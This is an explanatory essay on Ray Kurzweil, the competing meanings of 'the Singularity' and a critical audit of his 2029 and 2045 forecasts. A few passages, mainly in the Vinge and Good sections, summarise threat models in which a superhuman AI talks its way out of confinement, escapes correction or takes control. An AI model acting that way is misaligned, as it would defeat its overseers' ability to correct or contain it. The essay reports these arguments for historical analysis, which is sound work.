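# Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity movement and Silicon Valley's belief in AGI

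## Kurzweil and the three meanings of "the Singularity"

The Singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence, most likely in machines. A loose movement of writers, engineers and investors formed around this prediction in the United States from the 1980s onward. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948. Since the late 1980s he has forecast that computers will match human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he mostly looks forward to it. His books reached the technology industry well before deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, made such forecasts respectable there.

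Kurzweil made his name with machines that read text and recognize speech. In 1976 his company introduced a device that scanned printed pages and read them aloud for blind people, and his later companies sold speech-recognition software and music synthesizers. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls deciding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when they can be made to work in the laboratory. He therefore began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications improved, so that he could design products around the components that would exist at launch. In the 1980s he began to study forecasting for its own sake, using the same models to project technology to 2000, 2010 and 2020.

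Kurzweil developed his argument over five books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machine intelligence indistinguishable from a person's some time before 2050. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that a judge could not tell it from a human. *The Singularity Is Near* kept that date and added a far larger transformation in 2045. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) proposed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, works as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers that engineers could copy in software. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), published while he was working at Google, Kurzweil stood by both dates and predicted that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, making AI an extension of human minds rather than a competitor.

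Human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicts for 2029, means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Kurzweil often calls this "strong AI", in contrast to the "narrow AI" that reads electrocardiograms or routes phone calls. The more common name is now artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which most people treat as a synonym. Usage was looser at first. Ronald Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) described an IBM project that aimed at an "artificial general intelligence" with the abilities of a three-year-old, where "general" can only have meant breadth. Kurzweil's standard is higher than "human-level" suggests. He points out that an AI able to pass the Turing test would have to hide abilities well beyond those of the best humans in most fields, because a program that solved any mathematics problem on the spot would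 give itself away as a machine.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. Kurzweil holds a strong form of this view. He calls death a tragedy that people have talked themselves into accepting, and he defines human beings as the species that goes beyond its limitations. A singularitarian is usually someone who expects the Singularity and wants to help bring it about well. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, uses the word more broadly for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, even if they do nothing about it.

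### One word, several predictions

By 2007, singularitarians used "the Singularity" for several different predictions, some of which could be true even if others were false. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to distinguish them in a talk that September at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, held that time in San Francisco before an audience of about 600. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that wanted to make sure smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people and that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive lists the talk as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought", and MIRI (2007) posted a written version on 30 September.

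In that text, Yudkowsky (2007) names the schools the Event Horizon, the Intelligence Explosion and Accelerating Change. He gives each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict, and Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing all of these claims into "Singularity paste". He also rejected definitions that contained no argument. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, had once defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition, which picks out a date without giving any reason to care about it.

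Yudkowsky listed himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, so he was not neutral. But the division holds up well, because the texts behind it differ on what happens, when, and how badly it could go.

### The horizon past which prediction fails

The word in its modern sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He used it in a magazine article in 1983 and a novel in 1986, and explained it most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for as long as there has been technology, and people imagining the future assume that they still will be. Vinge argued that once technology produces something smarter, people will have to discard their old models. He had met this problem as a science-fiction writer. Writers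 who extrapolated carefully kept running into an "opaque wall" because they could not write convincing characters more intelligent than themselves, or the world such characters would make.

Vinge saw AI as only one possible route to superhuman intelligence, which might come from a single computer, from a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, from a close link between person and machine, or from biology. He thought the human-machine routes might well be easier than building a mind from nothing.

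Yudkowsky's version of the strong claim uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can say anything about a world that superhuman minds run. That conclusion looks too strong. A weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with great confidence, that it will win. You can predict an outcome without knowing the steps if you know the player's goal. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that detailed forecasts become of little use.

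Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, since the idea of a horizon does not itself imply a date. He acknowledged that the evidence was uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. If the minority was right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and Vinge accepted that the Singularity might then never come.

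An unpredictable future could still be a splendid one, so Vinge argued separately for the danger. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it weaker, so competition would favour machines without such rules. He listed human extinction as a possible outcome and added that it might not be the scariest one. But in the same paper he described immortality and a golden age as the best case, and he doubted that "good" and "evil" would still apply to what came after.

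### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, never used the word "singularity". His contribution was a short argument in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

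The idea was a little older than the paper. Good had written about it by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The timeline also includes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises show only that the machine can design a better successor. They leave open how much better, how long the work takes, and whether each further gain is harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's formulation adds the missing condition that the feedback runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to k others, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The total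 never passes 10 if k is 0.9, but if k is 1.1 it passes 1,000 within fifty rounds and keeps growing. Whether an explosion follows therefore depends heavily on k, which nobody had measured in 1965 or 2007.

Later writers have asked where the feedback would come from. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops: AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip design, and AI that improves the factories that make chips. Progress could speed up without new factories if software improvements are enough on their own, but if all three loops are needed, the explosion has to wait for factories to be built.

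Good's argument is conditional, so it gives no date for human-level AI. Good separately forecast that someone would, more likely than not, build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the conditional argument. The argument does suggest that AI would stay at the human level only briefly. Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money.

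The idea of danger appears in a condition that people often leave out when they quote Good's famous line about the last invention humans need ever make: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat includes the condition in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and also reports how Good's view changed. Good's 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which he submitted for an award ceremony but nobody read aloud, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

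Yudkowsky focused on the proviso. In a short introductory talk, he argued that all human minds occupy one small dot in the space of possible minds, and that "AI" refers to everything outside that dot. There is therefore no general answer to what "an AI" would do with its power, because it depends on which mind goes through the explosion. The outcome could be wonderful, but the first such machine would soon be beyond correction, so the need to get its goals right in advance was a reason to found an institute.

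### Accelerating change

Kurzweil's definition is the broadest. His first chapter defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to a general tendency of information technologies to improve exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to Yudkowsky, this school's core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have lived through, and so expect too little. Its strong claim is that the exponential curves are also smooth enough to predict when new technologies will arrive.

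That makes accelerating change the only meaning of the Singularity from which a date for human-level AI follows directly. In a set of questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that matching human intelligence is "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. Sixteen years is a long gap by the standards of the other schools. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". In Kurzweil's account, companies, patients and legislatures have time to adjust, and people can merge with the machines step by step.

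The danger in Kurzweil's account comes from what powerful tools let people do. He worries most about engineered viruses, then about self-replicating nanotechnology. When the interviewer asks what would protect humanity from a pathological AI, he answers that only a more intelligent AI could, and refers the reader to a later chapter for his strategy on unfriendly ones. He calls the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian, but the phrase "radically optimistic view", from the publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Near*, is closer to the overall tone. In the 2024 book he is graver and accepts that human survival is in question if societies handle the transition badly. Even there, much of the reassurance comes from the merger of humans and AI, because controlling a superintelligence is a less pressing problem if it is an enlarged humanity.

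Kurzweil also uses the other two ideas, so a reader could finish the book believing in all three schools without noticing that they are separate. He quotes Good's paragraph and a long passage from Vinge. In the question-and-answer text, machines gain access to their own designs and improve themselves in an ever faster cycle, and the name "Singularity" comes from the difficulty of seeing past an event horizon.

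Kurzweil sees machine self-improvement as a continuation of past progress, whereas Good saw it as a break. Kurzweil argues that unaided humans would eventually be too slow to sustain the growth curve, and that machines that redesign themselves take over in time to stop it from flattening. He insists that the growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture. He writes that seeing past the horizon is difficult, "although not impossible", and spends several hundred pages describing what lies beyond it. So he accepts the core claims of the other two schools and rejects their strong claims, which is more or less what Yudkowsky's scheme predicts. Yudkowsky's example of the conflict is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts Vinge, because it tries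 to second-guess a superhuman mind, and it contradicts the explosion school, because progress should then run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve.

Kurzweil and Vinge even disagree about what John von Neumann meant by the word. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" in human history. Kurzweil reads the remark as an early statement of his own view, in which acceleration leads to a rupture. Vinge quotes the same sentence but concludes that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress and had missed what mattered, the creation of a superhuman intellect.

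### Two test cases

The meanings are easiest to distinguish by imagining futures in which one applies and another does not. Information technology could improve exponentially for decades without any machine ever taking over its own improvement. A self-improving machine could also appear in a world where progress in general has been slow.

| Meaning of "Singularity" | Exponential progress, no self-improving machine | Self-improving machine, slow general progress |
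|---|---|---|
| Horizon (Vinge) | No, with one exception | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | No | Yes, if the feedback is strong enough |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Yes as a trend, doubtful as an event | No |

In a world of steady exponentials, computers get cheaper every year, medicine and manufacturing follow, and human engineers remain in charge of the next design. By definition, this world has no intelligence explosion. Vinge would not call it a Singularity either, because for him "superhumanity is the essence", and without it he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. But his routes to superhumanity include improving people. If steady progress produced brain implants that made their users superhuman, the world would reach his horizon without any self-improving machine. Those users would presumably start designing better implants, though, which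 would create something like Good's loop in people.

In this scenario, the trend Kurzweil's school predicted holds, and most of what he promised for the 2020s comes true. The Singularity of 2045 is less clear, because he himself holds that unaided human designers would become the bottleneck. Human-level AI could still arrive, as long as adding machine researchers to the human ones sped up the work too little to set off a chain reaction, with k remaining below 1. A person could therefore expect AGI, put a date on it and invest accordingly, without believing that AI will leave its makers far behind or that the future is impossible to predict.

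The opposite case requires a world without much acceleration, which some people think we live in. At the 2007 Summit, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. According to Bailey, Kurzweil replied that his claims mostly concern information technology, and that output figures miss how much better the products have become. Suppose growth stays as steady as Norvig described, and a small team then finds a program that can rewrite itself into a better one on ordinary computers. This would be Forethought's software explosion, which requires no new chips. If each improvement led to more than one other, Good's claim would hold, and Vinge's would too once the program surpassed its makers.

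The accelerating change school would be wrong in that world, even though technology afterwards moves faster than ever before. The school claims that change feeds on itself along a smooth path that people can predict. In that world, the path is nearly flat until a sudden jump, so people watching the charts would have no warning.

So no single piece of evidence can confirm or refute "the Singularity" in all three senses. A long decline in the price of computing supports Kurzweil but barely affects Good's argument. A program that made real discoveries in AI design would support Good even in a stagnant economy. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the three schools at the Summit: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other."

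The public has rarely distinguished the three meanings. In 2023 the Axios article *The singularity is here, again* defined the Singularity as the point where AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind, which is close to Good's meaning. It added that some believers expect extinction and others a merger with machines, and it credited Kurzweil with popularizing the concept. People around the movement did know the difference. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of its organizations, says that Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion while Kurzweil promoted accelerating change, and that the institutions they inspired shared almost nothing except the word.

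The split roughly matches the division between optimists and worriers. SIAI, the main early organization devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, drew its purpose from Good's proviso. Kurzweil, his readers and the organizations built around his ideas drew theirs from the exponential curve, which can be extrapolated to human-level AI without any argument about control. Belief in AGI therefore didn't logically depend on the people who feared it, though it may have depended on them in practice, because the two groups quoted the same authors and met at the same conference.

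If the optimistic current alone gave technology leaders their belief in AGI, the industry would have talked about AGI and raised money for it even if nobody had founded an organization to warn of the danger, and it is a mistake to trace that talk to AI risk advocates. If it did not, the advocates helped create the ambition they hoped to restrain, and part of the industry's confidence that AGI is coming rests on their arguments.

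## Kurzweil's argument for human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast combines an extrapolation with an engineering estimate, and anyone with a calculator can check it. In *The Singularity Is Near* and the essays around it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and it will go on growing after any particular technology reaches its limits.
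2. A computer needs to perform about 10^16 calculations per second (ten million billion) to do what a human brain does.
3. The software will arrive about a decade after the hardware, through study of the brain and through machine learning.
4. So a machine will match a person by 2029, and the Singularity will come in 2045.

Kurzweil's evidence was the price and speed of old computers, the chip industry's plans and published brain research. He did not need an AI risk organization to supply his premises, and he published the law and the 2029 date in 1999, the year before SIAI existed. He also wrote about what could go wrong, but none of the premises behind his dates concerns danger.

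### The law of accelerating returns

Moore's law covers only transistors on chips, and Kurzweil wanted a trend that would continue beyond them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The series ran from electromechanical census machines through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling about once a year when he wrote.

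He explains the curve by feedback: engineers use the computers they have to design better ones. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains the model. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

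V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which changes the second equation to dW/dt = c₂NV. If N also grows exponentially, then so does the growth rate of knowledge. He calls this double exponential growth.

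The model explains less than it seems to, because its result depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. If each advance makes the next one harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W instead of W, growth is only quadratic. Kurzweil considers the opposite case, dW/dt = W², in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential better. The case for the law therefore depends on the historical data used to choose between the models.

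Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. Three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would then become the sixth technology in the series.

The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), thought this was the only part of the book worth taking seriously. He pointed out that transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years if the trend continued, and that the industry had plans for only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. He complained that Kurzweil dismissed such limits.

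Tyler Emerson, then the executive director of SIAI, an AI risk organization, defended Kurzweil's premise in the comments under the review, using evidence that Kurzweil had collected. Emerson argued that growth had persisted for a century through five technologies, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected it to stop. A commenter called abb1 replied that anyone who accepts that there is a limit somewhere is only guessing where it lies. Emerson then cited the MIT professor Seth Lloyd, who had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 operations per second. The fastest machine then planned would perform 10^16. abb1 thought this a much better argument than the appeal to a century of growth, since plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Lloyd's figure leaves enormous room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly engineers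 will make progress. Emerson also said that trends of this kind were more useful qualitatively than quantitatively, which is an awkward concession because Kurzweil's argument uses them mainly to predict a date.

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that growth in nature follows S-curves and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart at that stage. When a standard S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it lies only 10 percent below the exponential it started on, a gap too small to see on a chart covering a trillionfold improvement. Kurzweil replies that he already allows for S-curves, since each new technology starts another one. But the whole sequence could also be an S-curve, and past shifts from one technology to the next can't rule that out.

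Critics also object to Kurzweil's choice of examples. He fills his second chapter with logarithmic plots, from the price of memory to the number of internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls the chapter a wake-up call for people who are not used to exponential change, but objects that he seems to have cherry-picked the technologies that fit. Quiggin had made a similar point about cars, noting that the average American was spending more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier. This objection undermines Kurzweil's law as a general truth about technology, but the 2029 forecast requires only that computing keep getting cheaper.

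Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates over whether AGI will transform society stem more from different views of the history and future of technology than from facts about the machines. Kurzweil's dispute with Modis fits this description. They agreed that computing had improved exponentially for a century but disagreed about what sort of process this was.

### The brain in calculations per second

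Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by taking a small part whose function engineers have reproduced, and scaling up. His first example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who studied the layer of the retina that detects edges and motion. This layer makes about ten million detections per second, and Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that each takes about 100 computer instructions. That comes to a billion instructions per second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second.

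Two other cases give similar results. Lloyd Watts, who built software that imitates parts of the auditory system, needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The brain regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the total is again about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which makes 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 to be conservative. In the 2001 essay he had used 2 × 10^16, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

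The agreement between the cases is less reassuring than Kurzweil suggests. All of them scale up from part of the brain as if the rest were the same, and two of them start from the processing of sights and sounds, which engineers understand best. The parts that plan or reason might take far more computation to imitate. A single neuron may also do more than pass a signal on. Kurzweil allows for this when he considers copying a particular person's mind, raising his figure to 10^19 to cover the more complex interactions inside neurons. Dettmers (2015), a deep learning researcher, took those interactions to be part of ordinary thought and estimated about 10^21, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's working figure.

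### Working out the date

If the doubling time is constant, the year in which $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing is:

starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ starting value)

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says personal computers of the day could perform more than 10^9 calculations per second. Going from 10^9 to 10^16 is a ten-million-fold increase, or 23.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, personal computers would reach 10^16 in 2028.

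Kurzweil's own date is earlier because his doublings get faster. The formula in his appendix, fitted to the twentieth-century machines, puts the calculations per second that $1,000 buys at

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This equals 10^16 when 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) is 4.5, which happens in late 2022, and Kurzweil rounds the date to 2023. He had used the same formula in 2001, when he said that the figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation neural networks perform, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. Elsewhere in the 2005 book he reads 2025 off a chart, then brings the date forward to about 2020 by counting specialized chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He adds about a decade for software, which gives the end of the 2020s.

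By 2024, when he published *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil put the doubling time at about 16 months. The table applies the simple formula to that figure and two others, starting from 10^9 in 2005. The dates are for hardware alone.

| Doubling time | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^16 | Brain at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2022 | 2028 | 2035 |
| 16 months | 2027 | 2036 | 2045 |
| 24 months | 2038 | 2052 | 2065 |

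Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, from 10^16 to 10^18, requires about 6.6 more doublings, because 2^6.6 is about 100. At 16 months per doubling, that delays the predicted date by about nine years. The date depends only on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so a hundredfold error does much less damage here than it would in most engineering estimates.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would be delayed by only about eight years if his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain were too low by a factor of a thousand, and by about 21 years if it were too low by a factor of a billion. These short delays depend on computing power doubling in less than ten months, and on the doubling time continuing to shrink. If computing power instead doubled every 16 months, the delays would be about 13 and 40 years.

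An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait for hardware proportionally. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, increasing the doubling time from 12 months to 24 moves the hardware date from 2028 to 2052. If growth stops before computers reach the brain's level, there is no date. A software delay also counts in full, because Kurzweil adds the time needed to write the programs to the hardware date. If they take fifty years to write instead of ten, human-level AI comes forty years later.

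Since then, the computing power that $1,000 buys has grown quickly, but it had not reached 10^16 calculations per second by 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 at a list price of about $2,000, performs about 10^14 ordinary 32-bit operations per second. That is roughly 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, not counting the rest of the computer, or about fifty thousand times the 2005 figure. The gain implies a doubling every 15 months or so, and it far exceeds the hundredfold gain that Quiggin could find in the industry's plans. Per $1,000, the card still falls short of 10^16 by a factor of about 200, or about six if one counts the crudest 4-bit operations that AI programs can use.

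Growth remained exponential but did not accelerate as Kurzweil had predicted. His fitted formula implies a doubling time of under 11 months by 2024, against the 16 months he now gives. He was also wrong about how the growth would continue. Nanotubes never replaced the integrated circuit, which kept improving past the date when he expected it to be replaced, helped by chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once.

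### Where the software would come from

In 2011 Japan's K computer, in Kobe, passed 10^16 calculations per second, about when Kurzweil had expected a supercomputer to do so. By his estimate that was enough processing power to match a human brain, but nobody had a program that would make the computer think.

Kurzweil had never claimed that hardware was enough. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accept the hardware forecast but that the software is more controversial. His preferred way to develop the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region does and write software that does the same. He expected that by 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and scan the brain from inside. In the 2005 book, he argued that this research was also growing exponentially, since the resolution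 of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year.

In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument and finds that Kurzweil never measures the speed of brain science in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. He shows only that the field is moving fast in some sense, so the decade he allows for software is a guess. Doubling the data about the brain doesn't double our understanding of it, and he doesn't measure how much is left to understand.

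Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made this their main objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which *Technology Review* published in October 2011. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large institute for brain research. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would be ready by 2045. Science had only begun to understand the brain, and progress would have to speed up massively to meet Kurzweil's timetable. They expected it to slow down instead, because each discovery about a complex natural system tends to expose more complexity underneath, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

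In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since the only work by Kurzweil that the article cited was the 2001 essay. His main reply was that the brain's design contains relatively little information. The human genome's roughly three billion letters take up less than a billion bytes, and they compress to about 50 million bytes because much of the genome is repetitive. About half of that concerns the brain, so the brain's trillions of connections can't each have a separate design, and the plan behind them is smaller than many commercial programs. He also rejected the idea that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

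The genome does limit how complicated the brain's basic design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to discover. A cell reads the genome with chemistry that the genome does not specify, and the resulting brain needs years of experience before it can do anything clever. The planning problem also favors Kurzweil's argument more than most examples would, because programmers knew exactly what counted as a solution and only had to find it faster. In 2011 nobody knew exactly what would count as a solution for general intelligence.

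In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon questioned the assumption that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. He argued that a good enough scan would let engineers simulate a brain without knowing how it works. He was right that they didn't need to understand intelligence first, although scanning turned out not to be the way to build it.

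AI advanced by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks are loosely based on biology, with many simple units that adjust the strength of their connections, but nobody built them by copying a scanned brain. According to Dettmers, deep learning had solid ideas since the 1990s, but computers were too slow to make them work. Graphics chips removed that obstacle, and progress was rapid. Cheap computing thus led to better software more directly than Kurzweil had argued, because researchers could try old ideas at a larger scale and programs could learn from data what nobody knew how to code by hand.

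So Allen and Greaves were largely right about brain science but wrong to think that it would hold AI back. Their argument required all three routes to fail, and building AI from scratch succeeded well enough to refute it. Kurzweil's favoured route did not work either, but he had also described another. In the 2001 essay he predicted that people would train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. He gave this idea only a paragraph and considered slicing up frozen brains the most compelling plan, but companies later trained language models in a similar way.

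### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil arrives at the later date, 2045 for the Singularity, by comparing machines with humanity as a whole. He assumes ten billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each, or 10^26 in all. In the early 2030s, he calculates, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will have a total capacity of 10^26, equal to that of all human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity because it doesn't yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he projects, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new machines will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

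AI Impacts asks why a billion is the right number. A billion might work as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, but Kurzweil does not explain why doubling the world's stock of thought every year would not transform the world in the 2030s. AI Impacts also notes that he compares brains with the machines produced in a year, when he should compare them with all the machines in use. This error makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

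The growth he assumes is a more serious problem. Going from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. He also gives a higher figure of 10^20 for the 2030s, which counts specialized chips and borrowed internet capacity, but that would still require a doubling every eight months. At one doubling every 16 months, the 30 doublings would take 40 years and put the event in the 2070s. Even the appendix to his own book doesn't have $1,000 buying 10^26 until about 2049. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, quotes him as expecting people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", which keeps his original date but lowers the multiple from a billion.

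Economists have questioned whether so much cheap computing would change the world as Kurzweil expects. The argument in Quiggin's review depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly buyers respond when the price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and total spending on it rises by about 40 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spending falls by about 30 percent. After many halvings, computing dominates the economy in the first case. In the second, it is nearly free and hardly matters, and growth depends on everything that computers haven't improved.

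Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the elasticity of demand was slightly above one. Kurzweil's figures also suggest this. He reports that chip makers' revenue grew by 17 percent a year for half a century while their prices fell by 40 to 50 percent a year, which implies an elasticity of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 if one ignores overall economic growth. The law of accelerating returns also depends on the elasticity, because Kurzweil gets his double exponential from ever larger spending on computers. If the elasticity were below one, that spending would shrink as prices fell, and the second exponential would disappear.

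William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested economic data for signs of an approaching Singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his growth model, output takes off if computing can substitute easily enough for labour and other ordinary inputs. He worked out which trends should appear in the statistics as the take-off approaches, such as accelerating productivity growth. He concluded from his tests that the Singularity was not near.

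In the 2005 book Kurzweil wrote that productivity was reaching the steep part of the curve, and that share prices ought to triple once investors understood this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth kept to its trend from 2002 to 2024, exceeding 3.5 percent only in 2004, as a housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle" in the 2024 book. His older defence, which he also used against Norvig, is that official statistics miss improvements in quality. That may be true, but improvements the statistics miss aren't evidence that measured growth is about to rise sharply.

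The tests of past growth count against Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration was already under way and visible in 2005, but they don't refute the 2029 date. They can't detect a technology that doesn't exist yet, and a machine could match a person in the laboratory well before its effects appeared in national accounts.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often defends his forecasts by pointing to earlier ones. In 2010 he reviewed the predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, for a total of 86 percent, a figure his admirers like to quote. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports this score and adds that independent estimates are much lower.

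Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the best-known independent assessments. He split the book's predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. For 2009, the volunteers rated fewer than half of the statements true or weakly true. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated well over half false or weakly false. The Future of Humanity Institute was an AI risk organization, but Armstrong left the grading to the volunteers, who could look up what had happened and were better judges of the predictions than Kurzweil, who made them.

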